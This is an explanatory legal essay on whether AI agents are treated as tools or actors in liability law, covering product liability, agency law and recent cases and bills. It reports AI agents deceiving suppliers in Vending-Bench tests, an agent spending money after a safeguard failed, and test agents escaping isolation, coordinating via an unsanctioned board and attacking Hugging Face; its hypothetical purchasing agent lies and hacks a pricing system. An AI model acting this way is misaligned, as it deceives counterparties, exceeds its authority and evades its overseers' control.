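# Regulating AI agents as tools or as actors

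## The two framings and what a legal regime has to settle

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and acts through software or machinery. Companies use AI agents to write software, deal with customers, buy goods and manage stock. When an agent causes harm, courts and legislatures can respond in two broad ways. They can treat the agent as a product and look for responsibility among the people who made, sold or used it. Or they can treat what the agent did as conduct, which a court can judge, forbid or hold someone responsible for, roughly as it does with an employee's conduct. Each approach has its own rules, most of which predate AI agents, so someone who has lost money may have a good claim under one approach and none under the other.

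### Software that chooses the means

A payroll program carries out steps that a programmer wrote. If it underpays someone, the cause is a mistake in the code, a wrong entry or misuse, and an investigator can usually find the person responsible. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is much less predictable, but a person still reads each answer and decides what to do. An AI agent takes most of its steps without a person reviewing them in this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals under limited human oversight.

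Their opening example is a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small one in its office and told it to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude spotted a demand for speciality drinks and found suppliers. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The machine lost money over the month. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums are trivial, but a lawyer would struggle with the pattern, because nobody ordered the bad decisions and the loss came from a long run of small choices rather than one faulty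 output.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, tested the same trait more directly. They had an AI agent build a small web server with user authentication fifty times, and sabotaged the work with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent rarely repeated a command that had failed. It tried something else, sometimes a different programming language, and did not swap the goal for an easier one in any of the fifty runs. One task in a controlled setting proves little about other tasks. Still, the test shows a division of labour that makes AI agents awkward for the law, in which a person sets the goal and the agent picks the means, including means the person never thought of.

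Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the term has no legal definition, and AI agents fall under the EU's existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. In the United States, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page bill summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment, act autonomously "or according to preestablished rules", and make decisions with minimal oversight in service of a goal. Read literally, this definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as covering programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools on their own rather than answer a single prompt.

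### The tool framing and the actor framing

The tool framing treats an AI agent as an object, and existing law mostly starts there. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI is property, has no rights or duties, and so cannot itself be liable for anything. California's legislature has built on this view. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that a person who does harm with a tool is responsible for that harm, however clever or independent the tool may be.

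The committee knew of one defendant, Air Canada, that had tried the forbidden argument, but of none that had won with it. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. The airline refused to pay, and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

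The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software and AI systems as products, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue more generally for keeping the focus on people. They write that AI programs are technologies that some people use and that affect other people, and that the humans are "always the real parties in interest".

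Liability is hard to settle in the cases *Acting with AI* (2026) describes, where the user did not fully choose the harmful course of action and the developer, the company that built the model or the AI agent, did not specifically foresee it. California's statute does not resolve these cases. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI agent acted autonomously, but expressly lets them bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company may therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI agent would do, which relies on nearly the same fact as the barred argument.

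The actor framing starts from what the AI agent does. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call AI agents "a new type of actor" and are concerned with machines that do things that would be illegal if a person did them. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents. In a milder version, the AI agent has no duties, but its acts still count as acts, and courts attribute them to whoever it works for. Courts already do this with a legal agent, meaning a person who acts on behalf of another person (the principal) and under that person's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that an AI agent likewise pursues another party's objectives, but without the arrangements for identity, accountability and enforcement that have developed for human representatives. The milder version has precedent in American contract statutes, which have long accepted deals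 between "electronic agents" that no human reviewed.

The framings differ most in how autonomy affects liability. If a tool behaves in a way its owner could not have predicted, that tends to help an owner accused of carelessness. Gervais and Nay argue that autonomy has the opposite effect under agency law, because a principal who gives an agent wide discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. An instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" therefore increases the principal's exposure. They add that the deployer, the company or individual that puts the AI agent to work, often understands the system's limits better than the people who have to deal with it. The argument is strongest in contract, where the other side relied on the authority the AI agent appeared to have. Someone whose computer an AI agent has broken into did not rely on any such authority, so that case needs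 a different rule.

Few writers use only one framing. Ayres and Balkin insist on focusing on the humans, but they also want courts to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, a presumption that suits an actor better than a tool. *Acting with AI* classifies each episode separately, so the same system could be treated as a tool in one case and as something like an employee in another. Where someone used the system as a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. Where a person and an AI agent planned together, the nearest comparisons are with independent contractors and professional advisers. For "autonomous drift", where the AI agent departs from the authorised task, the paper draws on both strict product liability and the employment rule about workers who go off on errands of their own.

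### Acting without being a person

Many lawyers worry about describing AI agents as actors, because the things that act in law are usually legal persons, meaning humans, companies and anything else the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. According to *Operational Agency*, tort law, the law of civil wrongs, assumes either a tool with little autonomy under a legal person's control or a highly autonomous person with their own legal status. An AI agent fits neither assumption because it has plenty of autonomy but no legal status.

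Gervais and Nay separate three matters that people tend to conflate. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is who answers for its acts and what intent a court should assign to them. Governance covers the rules and institutions that manage risk and compensate the injured, such as liability regimes, regulation and insurance. A legislature can settle attribution and governance without settling status. Air Canada conflated status and attribution when it made a claim about its chatbot's status to escape responsibility for what the chatbot said. The tribunal could hold the airline responsible for everything on its website without deciding what a chatbot is.

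The law on animals shows that the separation is workable. Animals pursue goals and adapt, and lawmakers have mostly put the risk on owners and keepers, without making the animal a legal person or assigning it a guilty mind. A dog is property, but a case about harm it caused still depends on what the dog did. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports on a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous the system is and whether anyone can answer for it.

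Gervais and Nay reject the objection that a system with assigned intent and liability is a person in all but name. They argue that attribution works one doctrine at a time, whereas personhood brings its consequences all at once. Behaviour that helps to prove a design defect, for example, does not make the AI agent capable of signing a contract or committing a crime. The liability also falls on someone other than the AI agent. In *Anderson v TikTok*, a US federal appeals court treated the output of a recommendation algorithm as the platform's own expressive conduct. The AI agent also gains no right to own property, to sue or to claim constitutional protection.

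The reply is convincing as long as there is somebody to hold liable. The Harvard group's "wolves" are high-risk systems that run without meaningful oversight or anyone identifiable in charge, and attribution to a principal does not help a victim who cannot find one. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have described two remedies: tying every AI agent to a legally responsible human, or making it a legal person with its own assets to pay judgments.

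### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a purchasing agent, an AI agent built on another company's model, to buy its stock, and tells it to cut costs. While bargaining with a supplier, the purchasing agent falsely says that a rival has quoted a lower price. It also enters the supplier's pricing system without permission. The supplier loses $200,000. Nobody at the retailer or the model's developer told the purchasing agent to lie or enter the system, or knew that it had until afterwards.

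AI agents have already behaved in these ways. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each of the three models started with $500 and a vending machine and had one simulated year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. When Gervais and Nay ran a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, the AI agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Farrar recounts how OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

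### Five questions

Any legal regime for AI agents has to answer five questions, whichever framing it starts from, and none of them is whether the agent is a legal person.

1. *Whose act is it?* The false quote could count as the retailer's act, the developer's, both or nobody's. One route to an answer is vicarious liability, which makes one party, usually an employer, answer for a wrong that another committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The developer complicates matters because its influence over the AI agent continues after the sale, often out of sight. The legal scholar Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them.

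2. *What standard applies?* Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under that standard the supplier would have to show what a careful retailer or developer would have done differently. Strict liability applies even where the defendant took reasonable care. The EU directive imposes it on producers for defects, including, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, defects that arise from what a system learns after deployment. Ayres and Balkin add a useful minimum: nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human representative with an AI agent.

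3. *Must anyone have meant it?* Many offences and some civil claims have a mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence or claim requires. Even the word "lie" assumes one. If no human being intended the false quote and the purchasing agent cannot intend anything, a claim that depends on intent may fail altogether. Ayres and Balkin would close the gap by asking whether the people who designed and used the system behaved reasonably. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay look to the decision to deploy: someone who knows that a system may deceive, and releases it anyway without safeguards, may be reckless without having wanted any particular lie.

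4. *Who must take precautions beforehand?* Damages come after the loss. The developer could have tested its model for deception, and the retailer could have limited the systems that the purchasing agent was able to reach, but someone has to decide which of them must do so. The EU's AI Act divides such duties among providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles, and that AI agents upset all of these. Most of its substantive duties also apply only to "high-risk" systems, a class that does not automatically include AI agents, and the high-risk rules take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

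5. *Who can see what happened and stop it?* Weinstock points out that an AI agent may split a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human being can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Senator Warner's bill would require consumer-facing AI agents to keep records of their actions and to work under an authorisation that the user can revoke. The purchasing agent buys for a business, so a rule for consumers might never reach it. The retailer can switch it off and may have logs of what it did. The supplier, which has lost the $200,000, can do neither of those things and may not even know that it was bargaining with a machine.

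## Product liability: treating harmful behaviour as a defect

The supplier that lost $200,000 has no contract with the company that developed the purchasing agent's model, but a product liability claim does not require one. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that in the United States, anyone harmed by a product can claim against any company in its supply chain. The retailer only used the purchasing agent, so the developer is the obvious defendant.

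The supplier has to show that the AI agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the loss, and that product law compensates that kind of loss. It will probably fail on the last requirement in both America and Europe. The other requirements still matter to people with different kinds of loss, and applying them also requires deciding what makes a choice by software a defect.

### Is an AI agent a product?

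Product liability developed around physical goods, such as toasters. A client who loses money on a service, such as an accountant's advice, normally has to prove negligence. Gabison and Xian think that software has features of both products and services, and that greater autonomy makes AI agents more like services, so negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit them better. If courts agreed, the developers of the most autonomous systems would escape strict product liability, and deployers would become the main defendants.

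American courts also distinguish a product from the ideas it carries. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two readers relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal court in Florida drew a similar distinction in May 2025, in the best-known ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. The court let her product liability claim proceed because, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, it rested on defects in the app's design and not on what the chatbot expressed.

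The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. One trial judge decided that a claim could go forward, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so neither a jury nor an appeals court will test the reasoning in that case. Bexis (2025), who blogs for lawyers defending product cases, noted in December 2025 that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation.

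The distinction helps the supplier with the unauthorised entry into a pricing system, because that is not the expression of an idea. It could hurt the supplier with the false quote, which is a statement that the developer could compare to a sentence in a book. The supplier would do better to challenge the part of the system's design that let the purchasing agent send unchecked claims.

Legislation could settle whether AI systems count as products. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, summarises model legislation meant to bring the largest AI developers under the states' existing product liability laws. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would define an AI system as a "covered product".

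### Finding the defect in a behaviour nobody chose

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its warnings or its design.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Copies of a model are identical, so this category rarely fits. It might fit where an AI agent departs from the behaviour its developer specified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's AI agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation after a safeguard failed. If the developer's specification requires the user's approval before a purchase, a court can judge the product against that specification.

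Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would go further and classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants, who would no longer have to describe a better design. But somebody would still have to decide when training data are inadequate, and for a model trained on a large part of the internet there is no blueprint to compare them with. That decision seems likely to require asking, once again, what a reasonable developer would have done. Bexis points out that the AI LEAD Act contains no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

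Warnings do little to protect a supplier that negotiates with a retailer's AI system. The retailer can read "this system may invent facts when negotiating" and decide whether to use it, but the supplier never sees the warning.

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

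No engineer instructed the agent to invent a rival's quote, so there is no line of code to correct. The claimant has to look for a design defect in how people trained the model, which tools and permissions they gave it, and what checks they put between its decisions and the outside world, and then say which of these choices should have been different. The developer can answer that no known training method removes deception completely, or that a more timid model would be a worse negotiator. It cannot easily claim that the deception was a surprise, since Andon Labs and others have published tests in which leading models deceived suppliers.

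UIC Law Library observes that an AI system may change after release, so a chatbot that was safe at launch can become harmful later. This is also a problem for product liability, which traditionally depends on the product's condition when it left the maker's hands. That moment is hard to identify for an AI agent that the developer runs on its own servers and updates frequently, because the developer never fully hands it over.

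Florida's case against OpenAI faces these difficulties. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, asserts in a single sentence that ChatGPT is a product under Florida's strict liability laws. It then argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative design. A separate count alleges failure to warn.

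The state's argument about an alternative design is the weak part of its case. The state proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features", and says that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists and kept its safety research teams. Those last two proposals concern how the company is run, and a judge may want to know what the scientists would have changed in the product. The consumer-expectations argument is stronger because it does not require the state to explain how to build a better chatbot.

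Some bills would make it easier for claimants to prove a defect. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act keeps the concept of a reasonable alternative design but also covers designs that are "manifestly unreasonable" and lets courts infer a defect. The power to infer a defect matters most for AI agents. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while buying soft drinks, most people would conclude that it is defective before anyone has found the cause.

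### What a safeguard is worth

Lawyers and economists often use a formula to compare risks with precautions. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the developer could add a check that stops the purchasing agent from entering systems without permission or quoting prices it cannot source. The check costs $3,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 3% to 1%.

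| | Cost of check | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| With the check | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The check costs $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of expected harm (0.02 × $200,000), so leaving it out is unreasonable and a purchasing agent without it fails the risk-utility test. If the check cost $5,000, leaving it out would be reasonable and the supplier's design claim would fail, even though the supplier's loss would be just as large. Real figures are harder to get. A developer can run an AI agent through thousands of simulated negotiations and count the lies, but nobody knows how well those counts predict how often it would lie to real suppliers.

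Suppose the developer installs the check, leaving an expected $2,000 of harm a year. Under negligence, suppliers bear that loss because the developer has done everything reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer pays for it. A strictly liable developer would still install the check, since it faces $5,000 with the check and $6,000 without it, but it might decide not to supply the purchasing agent at all. If the deployment earns $1,500 a year after paying for the check, a developer liable only for negligence goes ahead and keeps the $1,500. A strictly liable developer expects to lose $500 and stays out unless the retailer is willing to pay at least $500 more.

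The economist Steven Shavell set out the difference between negligence and strict liability in 1980. Both rules can lead a company to take the right precautions, but only strict liability makes it count the harm that remains despite those precautions when it decides how much of a risky activity to carry on.

The label "strict product liability" is misleading here. Once the check is in place, the purchasing agent passes the risk-utility test, so its design is not defective and the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm. Gabison and Xian therefore say that an inquiry into design can resemble an inquiry into negligence. The developer would owe the remaining $2,000 only if a court judged the design by people's expectations instead, or if a legislature dropped the requirement of a defect.

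### Proving that the defect caused the loss

The supplier also has to show that the check would have prevented its loss. The purchasing agent's logs may settle this, if the supplier can get them. If the supplier has only the statistics, it can argue that the check would prevent two of every three losses, so omitting the check more likely than not caused this one.

A developer could skip a weaker check every year without ever paying damages, even though leaving it out would still be unreasonable. Say the check costs $1,000 and reduces the yearly risk from 3% to 2%. It would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is unreasonable. But it would prevent only one loss in three, so no supplier could prove from the statistics alone that the check would probably have prevented its own loss.

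Herbosch argues that this sort of problem is older than AI. Courts have developed ways to handle medical malpractice cases in which nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some American states compensate for the lost chance itself, which here would mean a third of $200,000.

Other people's choices complicate causation further. The Institute for Law & AI warns that courts may treat a malicious user's act as an intervening cause, which would free the developer from liability. The retailer was not malicious and asked only for lower costs, but it decided which systems the purchasing agent could reach, and the developer will certainly point that out.

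### Whose losses count

American product liability law compensates people for injuries and for damage to property other than the product itself. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has only lost money usually recovers nothing in tort. One justification for the rule is that a single accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not sue in negligence for their lost trade.

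The supplier is in much the same position, because it sold stock too cheaply but its property was not damaged. If the purchasing agent had corrupted the pricing database, the supplier could claim property damage, though courts disagree on whether data count as property. Fraud often falls outside the economic loss rule, but it requires a mental element, and no human intended the false quote. The retailer may also have received part of the $200,000 as cheap stock, which gives the supplier a reason to pursue the retailer instead.

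Congress could change this. The AI LEAD Act has a section on developers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer". *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) discusses Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which would cover financial harm.

Europe has gone further on software and evidence, but not on financial loss. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes software a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. This largely rules out the argument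 that nobody chose the behaviour.

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. This defence would be hard to establish for an AI agent that lies to suppliers, given the published tests.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which courts must presume a defect: the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical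 complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products. But a product that a software update substantially modifies can count as new, so an AI agent released in 2025 may come under the directive later.

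The supplier cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can and the supplier is a company. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, so a parent whose AI agent wiped the family's photographs could claim. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A self-employed trader in the supplier's place would be a natural person but still could not claim, because the loss would be purely financial.

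The European Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* describes it as a way to sue over the fault or omission of AI developers, providers or users. It would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, for companies as well as individuals. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The supplier therefore has to rely on national law. It will normally have to prove fault, and its chances vary by country. French courts, for example, compensate purely financial loss more readily than German ones.

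### Should developers be strictly liable?

The Trump administration now presents liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. Few precedents define who pays for the damage or how careful developers have to be, according to Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

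Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In the worked example, the developer would then have to pay the last $2,000.

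Supporters of strict liability rely heavily on the difficulty of obtaining evidence. In a one-page case for a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the relevant choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". The argument is persuasive as applied to American plaintiffs, but European-style disclosure rules and presumptions would solve part of the problem while keeping the requirement of a defect.

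Another argument concerns control. Gabison and Xian describe the theory that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Users often cannot tell whether an AI agent has a defect, and even if they can, they may be unable to fix it. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties, as Hawthorne supposes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, it is doubtful that negligence is an adequate framework, because a careful developer would owe nothing and the injured third party would bear the loss.

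The Future of Life Institute compares the most powerful AI systems to ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting, which already carry strict liability. American courts usually ask whether such an activity remains dangerous despite reasonable care and whether it is uncommon. A purchasing agent might meet the first condition but not the second, because businesses use such software every day. The institute's bill covers only the most powerful systems and catastrophic harm, which makes the comparison more plausible but means the bill would not apply to the purchasing agent's supplier.

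Opponents worry that liability would discourage useful activity. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Herbosch argues more precisely that some AI systems produce benefits their developers cannot charge for. Suppose the purchasing agent also saves the retailer's customers $800 a year. The deployment is then worth $2,300 against $2,000 of expected harm, but a strictly liable developer, who counts only the $1,500, still does not go ahead. Losing such deployments is a real drawback of strict liability, though it is less troubling where the customers' savings come from cheating the supplier.

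Developers also object that they cannot price the risk because they cannot foresee how customers will use their systems. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the risk by contract once the law makes clear who is liable. But contracts do not protect outsiders like the supplier, and the Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use them to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Pearson (2026) would protect end users with a "negligence shield". If careful users and careful developers both escape liability, the supplier again bears the remaining $2,000.

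Strict liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A company with $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of harm, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $49 billion. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

### AI agents that a developer never sells

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not on sale. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes them as instances of advanced models that OpenAI was testing, which escaped a supposedly isolated environment. More than 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 carried out the attack.

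American strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, so it does not fit a developer that runs an AI agent on its own computers for its own purposes, however bad the design. The victim can still sue for negligence, and could also argue that testing such an agent is an abnormally dangerous activity. That theory requires no sale. For example, a company that blasts rock on its own land is liable to neighbours it harms. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability proposal covers companies that "develop and release" powerful systems, which seems to exclude a model still under test.

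The European directive goes slightly further. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and it covers products that a company puts into service without selling them. A court would have to decide whether an internal test amounts to putting an AI agent into service in the EU. Even if it did, Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company, but an individual might be able to if the AI agents had destroyed their private files. Developers generally run a new model internally before they release it, so product law is weakest during the period when they know least about its behaviour.

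## Agency law: authority, contracts and loyalty

The supplier does have a contract with the retailer. If a human buyer had done the bargaining, agency law would decide whether the deal binds the retailer and whether the retailer is responsible for what its buyer said. American law does not apply those rules to software, though it often reaches similar results through other rules. Agency law also covers whether a representative is working in the interests of the person it represents, which product liability mostly ignores.

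### How agency works between people

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics whose summaries US courts often follow. Under its definition of agency, the principal must agree that the legal agent will act for it, and the legal agent must agree to work under the principal's control.

A legal agent can commit the principal only with authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates actual authority with an errand. At 3 p.m. a manager hands an assistant a document and says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant can send it for $75, $100 or $150, and chooses the $150 courier. Although the manager never approved that price, the choice was probably within the assistant's actual authority, because the job was urgent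 and the assistant could reasonably believe that the manager would accept the cost. If the manager had set a limit of $100, the assistant would have exceeded that authority and might have to pay the extra $50.

Apparent authority protects outsiders, who cannot see the company's instructions to its agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a vice-president of operations with a business card and a purchase order bearing that title. A supplier may rely on these and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately forbidden the vice-president to make it. The supplier's belief that the vice-president has authority must be reasonable and must come from something the company did. A stranger who merely claims to represent the company does not bind it. But the supplier can sue the stranger, because anyone who makes a contract for someone else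 implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty and care. A legal agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the difference. The agent must also work with normal competence and tell the principal what the principal would want to know. In return, the principal reimburses expenses and covers legal costs that arise from authorised work.

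### Why a program is not a legal agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's position that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be principals or agents. Under the Restatement, a legal agent must be a legal person. It must also consent to the relationship, which software cannot do.

The drafters qualified this with "at present", and Kolt points out that they cited only one article in support. Some scholars would apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful at that point, because a principal is not liable for acts outside a legal agent's actual or apparent authority.

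Chesterman's objection gives the supplier a good reason to prefer the tool framing here. If the purchasing software were a legal agent, the retailer could argue that the software had exceeded its authority, whereas an order placed through a tool is the retailer's own order.

### Contracts that nobody read

American contract statutes follow the instrument view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agents", but its official comments explain that these are tools and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

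Section 14 removes the objection that nobody read the contract, but it does not set out what happens when the software does something its user never wanted. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed this in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

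Suppose the retailer has told the purchasing agent never to spend more than $50,000 on one order. The supplier offers a bulk discount, the purchasing agent orders $120,000 of stock, and the retailer refuses delivery.

A human buyer would have had no actual authority to place this order, because it exceeded the retailer's limit. The retailer would still have to pay if it had put the buyer in charge of purchasing and had honoured similar orders before, since the supplier could reasonably believe that this one was authorised too. The AI purchasing agent probably binds the retailer as well, because the retailer set it up to place orders and did not tell the supplier about the limit.

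The retailer could still plead mistake. American courts can release a party from a contract that it made by mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, so what the supplier could reasonably believe matters here too. An order for $120,000 is unremarkable from a chain with forty shops, but the supplier ought to query one from a corner shop that usually spends $3,000. If the retailer had told the supplier about the limit, the supplier could hardly insist on the contract. The test is harder to apply when the supplier also uses an AI agent and nobody there held any belief about the order. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known, which is less helpful when the programmer did not choose the terms.

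The supplier loses one protection when the purchasing agent is an AI. If a human buyer had no authority of any kind, the supplier could sue the buyer personally, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued.

In the original case, the supplier wants to escape the contract because the purchasing agent invented a rival's lower quote. A fraud claim requires a mental element, but American contract law usually lets a party undo a deal it made because of a material false statement, even an innocent one, if it was justified in relying on the statement. Courts forgive much of the routine exaggeration by retailers and suppliers, but a specific false claim about a competing offer is different. In 1952, Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented another tenant's higher bid.

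The supplier could therefore return the payment and recover its stock, or the stock's value if the retailer has already sold it. This is a better result than product liability offered, and it does not require proof that the purchasing agent was defective. But it is available only if the court first treats the false quote as the retailer's own statement.

### When a system's words are the company's words

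*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about a chatbot and a bereavement discount, supports treating it that way. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. This defence was poor whether the chatbot was a tool or an actor, because companies are routinely held liable for what their human staff tell customers.

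The tribunal rejected this argument without needing agency law. It found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied, and held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one page over another.

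The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also rests on carelessness towards a customer, and two businesses bargaining against each other do not normally owe each other the same care. The supplier would therefore do better to ask a court to undo the contract than to copy Moffatt's claim.

In June 2026 a German court likewise treated the statements in Google's AI summaries, the generated answers shown with its search results, as Google's own. Google could argue more plausibly than Air Canada that the words came from somewhere else, because the summaries draw on other people's web pages. The court's decision to treat them as Google's matters because a search engine that only links to a false statement usually has more protection from liability than the person who made it.

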